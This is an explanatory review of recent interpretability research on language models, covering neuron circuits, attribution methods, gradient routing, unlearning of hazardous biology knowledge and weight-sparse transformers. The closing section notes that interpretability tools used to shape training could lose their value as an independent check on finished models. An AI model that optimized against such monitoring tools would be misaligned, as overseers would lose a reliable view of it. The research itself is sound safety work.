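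The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are, because it sends similar tokens to the same expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

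testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a more basic objection. Much of the reason for studying a model's internals is to anticipate bad behaviour in situations that nobody foresaw. Results on ordinary text say little about such situations, and the neurons that matter there may be ones whose activity on ordinary text is weak or rare.

### Readable neurons and tangled connections

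Neurons could still be readable if superposition occurs elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among the feed-forward (MLP) neurons.

The residual stream is much more crowded. A small language model that Goodfire has analyzed has 768 numbers per token in its stream and four layers of 3,072 neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector of 768 numbers to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. The model therefore has 12,288 of these vectors in a 768-dimensional space, where at most 768 can be at right angles to one another. This works as long as few neurons are strongly active at the same time.

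Linsefors argues that doing the same among the neurons themselves would create too much noise, and that the extra capacity would probably not be worth the effort of correcting the errors. In the worked example, when two of the three features are present, each reading drops from 1 to 0.5, and a layer that computes with those readings passes the error on. Her argument applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because compression is unnecessary when a model has spare capacity.

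Compression in the residual stream would leave the neurons interpretable but not the connections between them. Researchers measure how strongly one feature drives another in a later layer by the virtual weight, which is the direction the first feature writes multiplied by the direction the second reads. In the three-feature example, the virtual weight from feature 1 to a unit that reads feature 2 is −0.5, even though the two features are unrelated.

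In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They note that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that never occurred together in millions of tokens. A wiring diagram drawn from the weights alone would be full of these connections. Turner and colleagues also regard the neurons as polysemantic, so they would not accept Linsefors's division.

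*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) casts further doubt on treating features as directions. If features were directions, doubling a feature's vector should give more of the same feature. But Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activity at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated third. These results show that a direction has no fixed meaning independent of its length, although the vectors were trained to have these effects and so don't show how a model normally represents anything.

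### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few neurons are enough to explain one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers ranked the neurons with a gradient-based estimate of their influence, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the others to their average activity.

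They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

(preference with the circuit alone − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

If the preference for the correct verb is 4 units in the full model, 3.8 in the circuit alone, and 0 with everything ablated, the faithfulness is 0.95. In a second test, only the circuit was ablated, which should eliminate the preference.

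About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which is comparable to the best results with sparse autoencoders. Earlier studies had found that neurons did much worse, partly because those studies measured the branch's output after its last weight matrix had mixed the neurons together. Circuits at that point needed about 100 times as many units.

The connections were less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. This fits the idea that individual neurons are easier to understand than the connections between them.

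Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the intermediate step, Texas. In Llama, the method returned 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like the ones in Claude, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. The "state" group was the only one whose suppression didn't change the top answer.

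Choosing 23 neurons for their descriptions can make the explanation look neater than it is, because it leaves out the other 234. The interventions are better evidence than the labels. Across 50 such questions, changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

### Groups of neurons that recur

Whereas Arora and colleagues chose the behaviours in advance, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) identified them from data in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, recorded the most influential neurons for each, linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together, and divided the resulting network into communities. They then tested each community by ablating it on new prompts.

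The six neurons in one community, spread over six layers, make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". The table gives the median change in the model's prediction, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts stayed on throughout.

| Neurons active in the six layers | Median change |
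|---|---|
| All except the six | 4.99 |
| None except the four that stay on | 3.15 |
| Only the six and the four that stay on | 0.053 |

On most of these prompts, a handful of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers account for nearly all of the layers' effect. Oddly, removing the six neurons does more damage than removing almost all the neurons in these layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons promote different words, and the six normally counteract them.

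Removing any one of the six neurons hardly matters. In a test on 100 prompts, the average change stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, almost the same as with all six in place. Yet keeping only the most influential one reduced the damage from 4.56 to 0.68. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Ablating units one at a time would have made all six look unimportant. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

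Communities of at most 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. They could explain the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent of prompts. Most of the communities do simple things such as handling common phrases or suppressing particular words, while those that do retrieval or computation account for only 2.9 per cent of the prompts covered. The method looks at one token position at a time and can miss communities, so the true share of prompts that can be explained this way may be higher than 10.3 per cent.

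*Zoom In* argued that circuits are worth studying because claims about small parts of a network can be proved wrong, whereas testable claims about the whole network are hard even to formulate. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six published circuits for whether they preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

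### Decomposing the weights

Labels describe activity, but the weights determine what a network computes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divide up the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ UV^T

Each piece measures how much of one direction, V, is in the layer's input and adds that amount of another direction, U, to the output. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is a special case in which V picks out a single unit. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate overlapping features.

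Many such sums equal the same matrix. To choose among them, the method trains the pieces so that few are needed on any given token and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. The second requirement rules out some false explanations. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary under a method that only removed them together. Removing just one shifts the output by 5, so both have to count as important. There are too many combinations to check, so the training program uses gradient ascent to search for the ones that change the output most.

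Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to the small model with 768 numbers in its residual stream. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but the method used only 9,972 in total and about 205 per token. Allowing up to four times as many pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas sparse dictionaries tend to split their features further as they grow. Linsefors, who worked on the paper, doubts that there is superposition in the neurons, partly because the feed-forward layers had fewer pieces than neurons.

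The pieces often have a recognisable function. One piece in an attention layer responds to forms of "to be" and interacts with another that responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Most attention pieces span several attention heads, the units into which researchers usually divide such a layer.

How faithful the decomposition is depends on the test. With all its pieces active, the loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces active, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The output withstands 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations fairly well but breaks down completely by 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that complete resistance would not necessarily be desirable.

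Removing some unimportant pieces at random raised the small model's loss by only 4.8 per cent, to 2.84, but this undid 73 per cent of its training progress. The share would differ for a large model, but the 2.9 per cent rise in the neuron results may likewise hide the loss of rare or difficult abilities. Another approach is to train models in a way that makes them easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, does this by forcing most weights to be zero.

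### Whether gradient descent selects circuits

In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) came to think that describing training as natural selection among circuits assumes we can already tell where one circuit ends and another begins, which is the hardest part. The essay had started with that description, in which circuits that lower the loss grow and the rest disappear.

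Natural selection works on a population of individuals that vary and reproduce, while gradient descent changes all the weights of a single network at once. Circuits within that network can compete only through the error signal they share.

Two small linear networks show what this competition amounts to. In the first, two hidden units both help to produce an output of 1 from an input of 1. Each has an incoming and an outgoing weight of equal size, *u* for one unit and *v* for the other, and R = 1 − u² − v² is the remaining error. Gradient flow gives

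du/dt = Ru

dv/dt = Rv

Both weights grow by the same proportion, so their ratio never changes. If they start at u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the units end up supplying 80 and 20 per cent of the output. The weights stop growing once the error is gone, and nothing removes the weaker unit even though the stronger one could produce the whole output alone. Redundant groups like the six "an" neurons would be unsurprising if training often works this way.

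Adding a layer changes the outcome. Let each path have three equal weights, with no connections between the two paths. The equations become

du/dt = Ru²

dv/dt = Rv²

Now the stronger path grows by a larger proportion. The difference 1/v − 1/u stays constant, so from the same starting weights the paths end up supplying 99.5 and 0.5 per cent. Both networks have the same loss and data, so whether anything resembling selection takes place depends on depth.

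The first network also illustrates the problem of definition. Because its hidden units are linear, one can rotate them so that one unit carries the entire output and the other carries none. The network still computes the same function and trains in the same way, but it now seems to contain a single circuit that never competed with another. If the hidden units were rectifiers, this rotation would change the computation, so there is more reason to treat their neurons as real parts of the network.

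CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests first finding the things that training selects together, then defining circuits from them. By that standard, the first network has one circuit, because all four weights grow in proportion. The second has two, because one path grows about 124-fold and the other less than fivefold.

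## Using gradients to read and arrange what a network learns

Arora and colleagues found their circuit for subject–verb agreement by ranking neurons with a gradient-based estimate of influence. Backpropagation makes such estimates quick to compute. Researchers replace the loss with a score they want to explain, such as how much more likely the model is to output "are" than "is", and a single backward pass gives the derivative of that score with respect to every unit. They can also alter the backward pass during training to choose where in the network a feature forms.

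### Gradient times activation

The standard test of a unit's influence is activation patching. Researchers replace the unit's activity with its value from a different input and measure how the score changes. As Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, point out, the cost grows with the number of units and soon becomes prohibitive in a large language model. A cheaper method, attribution patching, uses the gradient as first-order credit:

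change in M ≈ (∂M/∂a)(a′ − a)

Here M is the score, *a* is the unit's activation and *a′* is the replacement. Ablation sets *a′* to zero, so the estimated drop in the score is the unit's gradient times its activation.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way from *a* to *a′*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example where this goes wrong. Their function has a single input, but a hidden unit with activity *a* can take its place:

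M = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

If a score rises from 0 to 1 as a unit's activation *a* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, the gradient is zero when *a* is 2. Gradient times activation therefore gives the unit no credit, even though ablating it would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Their repair, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black image or zero activity. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual value x:

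attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the unit the correct attribution of 1. The attributions of all inputs always add up to the total change in the score. Averaging along the line takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations instead of one.

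Researchers who study language models average the gradient at points between a corrupted input and the original. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this scores all components at once, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a remedy for flat spots, where a single gradient fails.

Even when the attributions sum to the correct total, a unit's share may differ from the effect of ablating it. Suppose the score is the smaller of two activities, which are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the first unit, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, but removing either unit would reduce the score to 0. Or suppose the score is the sum of two activities, capped at 1, and both are 1. Each unit gets half the credit, although removing either one changes nothing. The six redundant "an" neurons in Llama are like the second example, so the choice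 between attribution and ablation can change which neurons look important.

In real transformers, *AtP* (2024) found that gradients miss important components when attention is saturated, and also when large positive and negative effects cancel. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change. The curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost unrelated. A correction therefore has to take in the rest of the network. Theirs adds the second-order term

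½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in activity and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. This takes one more backward pass.

For large changes, the method divides the path into steps and corrects each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task on a model of that size. The saturated unit has zero curvature as well as zero gradient at *a* = 2, so a single correction adds nothing. Five steps of 0.4 reach the sloping part of the curve and give an estimated drop of 0.8, close to the true drop of 1.

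### A softer backward pass

The gradient vanished in that example because a rectifier was off. In an image classifier, many rectifiers are off for any given photograph, and no gradient passes back through them. A tiny change to the image can switch some rectifiers on and others off, which is one reason a picture of the gradient usually looks like noise.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, soften this switch in the backward pass and leave the forward pass alone, so the network's answers stay the same. In the first version of the work, which called the results excitation pullbacks, the backward pass multiplies the signal at each rectifier by

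σ(x / 0.3)

where *x* is the unit's total input and σ is the logistic curve. A unit with a total of −0.1 passes back 42 per cent of the signal instead of none, and a unit with a total of 0.1 passes back 58 per cent instead of all of it. The softened signal is meant to approximate the average over many similar images.

To see which features the network associates with a class, Satkiewicz and colleagues changed photographs in about ten steps along this softened signal. When they chose the class "ostrich", recognisable necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich. The same number of steps along the ordinary gradient mostly produced noise.

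A later version tested three networks on 1,000 photographs, comparing gradient-based explanations with matched pullback-based ones. The pullbacks did better in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in seven, with seven unclear. On ResNet50, a score for how much of the attribution falls on the target object rose from 0.63 to 0.75. The tests cover only image classification, and the first version worked less easily on a newer set of ResNet50 weights.

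*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives an older reason to be careful with altered backward passes. It examined eight methods that alter the backward pass and found that seven produced explanations that did not depend on the weights of the later layers. That can't be entirely true of the pullbacks, because their pictures change with the chosen class. But the softened pass does give credit to units that were off and contributed nothing. A clear picture of an ostrich may therefore show what the network responds to in general better than it shows why the network classified this particular photograph as it did.

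### Gradient routing

Changing the backward pass during training has a more lasting effect, because it changes the weights. In gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, the researcher decides which examples may update which part of the network. The usual recursion for the error signal gains one factor:

δⱼ = mⱼ f′(xⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

The mask mⱼ is usually 1 or 0 and depends on the example. When it is 0, the unit still takes part in the forward pass, but no error signal goes back through it. Layer-wise training blocks gradients at the same places for every example, but here the mask can differ between an example about viruses and one about cooking.

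The first experiment used an autoencoder that compresses handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Cloud and colleagues used masks so that the digits 0 to 4 updated only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half of the encoding alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time. Training a network on only one set of digits does not achieve this, because an encoding learned from one set also worked well for the other. Besides the masks, a penalty on the size of the encoding encouraged the halves to specialise.

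*Gradient Routing* also trained a language model with 303 million weights, using masks that let gradients for the token "California" pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that dimension was also the one most associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, whose gradients had not been masked. Adding a constant to it made the model write about California. The masks did not change the architecture, the text or the forward pass, so credit assignment alone can determine where a feature forms.

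### Why related computation gathers in one place

Cloud and colleagues call this gathering of unlabelled material absorption. The linear network with two hidden units, whose weights *u* and *v* grew at the rates Ru and Rv while an error R remained, shows how it could work. Now suppose a fraction *p* of the examples carry a label, and labelled examples may update only the first unit:

du/dt = Ru

dv/dt = (1 − p)Rv

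If both weights start at 0.1 and half the examples have labels, the first unit ends up producing 90.5 per cent of the output and the second 9.5 per cent. The first unit grows faster, and because it also contributes to the output on unlabelled examples, it reduces their error too. Little error is then left for the second unit to learn from before it can catch up. Removing the first unit therefore removes most of the ability, even though half the examples had no label.

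Data filtering, which deletes the labelled examples, does much worse in this network because the remaining half of the examples is enough to teach it the whole output.

The explanation also implies that absorption should fail if the first unit takes part only in labelled examples. That unit could not reduce the error on unlabelled examples, so the second unit would learn everything from them. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with a design of this type, which sends labelled and unlabelled text through separate experts. Deleting the expert for the unwanted text did not remove the ability unless every example had a label.

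### Removing what a model has learned

The practical aim is unlearning, or removing a capability so that a little further training can't restore it. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed the forest stories to them, and deleted those neurons after training. When some forest stories lacked labels, this method raised the loss on forest stories more than data filtering did. It also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text was routed.

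In a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first harmed performance on both biology text related to hazardous research, where the loss rose by 1.69, and ordinary web text, where it rose by 1.94. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by retraining it on two documents. The loss on the biology text was still 0.182 above its original value, compared with 0.032 for web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the 0.182 figure, so the removal went beyond those words. The effect is still modest, since a rise of 0.182 means that the model typically gives the right token about 17 per cent less probability.

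Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a tighter version called selective gradient masking. The original mask stops the error signal at a unit's output, which protects the weights leading into the unit but not the ones leading out of it. In the two-unit network, this leak would raise the second unit's share from 9.5 to 22 per cent. Selective masking runs the full backward pass and then sets the gradients of all the protected weights to zero. It sorts the training text into three groups:

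1. Text that clearly belongs to the unwanted subject updates only the designated weights.
2. Text that clearly doesn't belong to it runs with the designated weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. Everything else trains the whole model in the usual way.

Shilov and colleagues first removed Spanish from a bilingual model. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the rest of the model learned as much from 144 million Spanish tokens as it would have from 965,000 in ordinary training, a leakage of 0.7 per cent. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. They also looked for absorption directly, and found that in a trained model with no masks applied, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the designated weights than in the others.

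In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The designated part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. For any given loss on other subjects, the model had a higher loss on biology than models trained on filtered text. The method used about 5 per cent more computation. To test how thoroughly the knowledge had been removed, they retrained the models on biology until they matched a model trained on unfiltered text.

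| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, a method applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out related sciences as well | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was much harder to undo than unlearning applied after training, but no harder than strict filtering. The masked model retained more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strictly filtered one. The models were small, and the researchers measured loss, not whether anyone could get dangerous help from them. They also expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

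### Forcing most weights to zero

Gradient routing controls where a network learns a chosen subject, but it doesn't make the computation there easier to follow. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to make the computation readable throughout the network, without controlling where anything is learned. They train weight-sparse transformers with the ordinary gradient of the next-token loss, but after each update they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

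They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

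1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the string ends.

A circuit this small gives testable predictions about a model's behavior. Another model determines how many brackets to close by averaging the output of a bracket detector over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as a flat one. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

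Sparse training also seems to help us understand the connections between neurons, which were the harder part of ordinary transformers to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser worsens its predictions. A larger model improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. The team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and suggests using them to study patterns that larger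 models may share.

### Choosing what each example teaches

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay by its chief scientist Tom McGrath, proposes controlling training more finely by looking at what a gradient would teach a model and accepting only part of it. McGrath calls this intentional design. His example is a text in which a model solves a maths problem while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate.

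Goodfire looks inside the gradient using the same product as attribution. For each feature from a sparse autoencoder, it multiplies the feature's activity by the inner product of its direction and the gradient in the residual stream, then averages over the text. The result is a labelled list, which in the example includes arithmetic and pirate speech, along with incidental properties of the text such as an encouraging tone. A language model could read the list and choose what to keep. A feature with zero activity always gets a score of zero, so the list can't include a feature that the data would bring into use for the first time.

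McGrath reports that deleting the pirate component from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. The same happens in the two-unit network. If the first unit can never learn, the error R stays large, and the second unit grows until it supplies the whole output. Gradient routing avoids this problem by letting the designated unit remove the error.

Goodfire's slogan is therefore not to fight backpropagation. The company aims to shape the loss landscape (how the loss depends on the weights) so that learning the unwanted lesson no longer lowers the loss. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath gives the example of inoculation prompting. If the training prompt asks for pirate speech, the model can fit the text by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to talk that way all the time. But the prompt is the same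 for every example, and Goodfire wants control that responds to each one. McGrath writes that algorithms for selecting from the list exist but doesn't describe them. Goodfire has held back some details for commercial and safety reasons, which makes this part of the proposal hard to assess.

The main concern is that an internal measurement can lose its meaning once training uses it as a target. Some researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent check on finished models, which would be much less useful if the same tools had shaped the training. McGrath calls this a real tension and suggests keeping some tools for training and others for testing. He concedes, however, that most of the successful tools share an assumption about how models represent things, which limits how independent the test could be. In the interview, McGrath said that nobody should use these techniques on a frontier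 training run yet.
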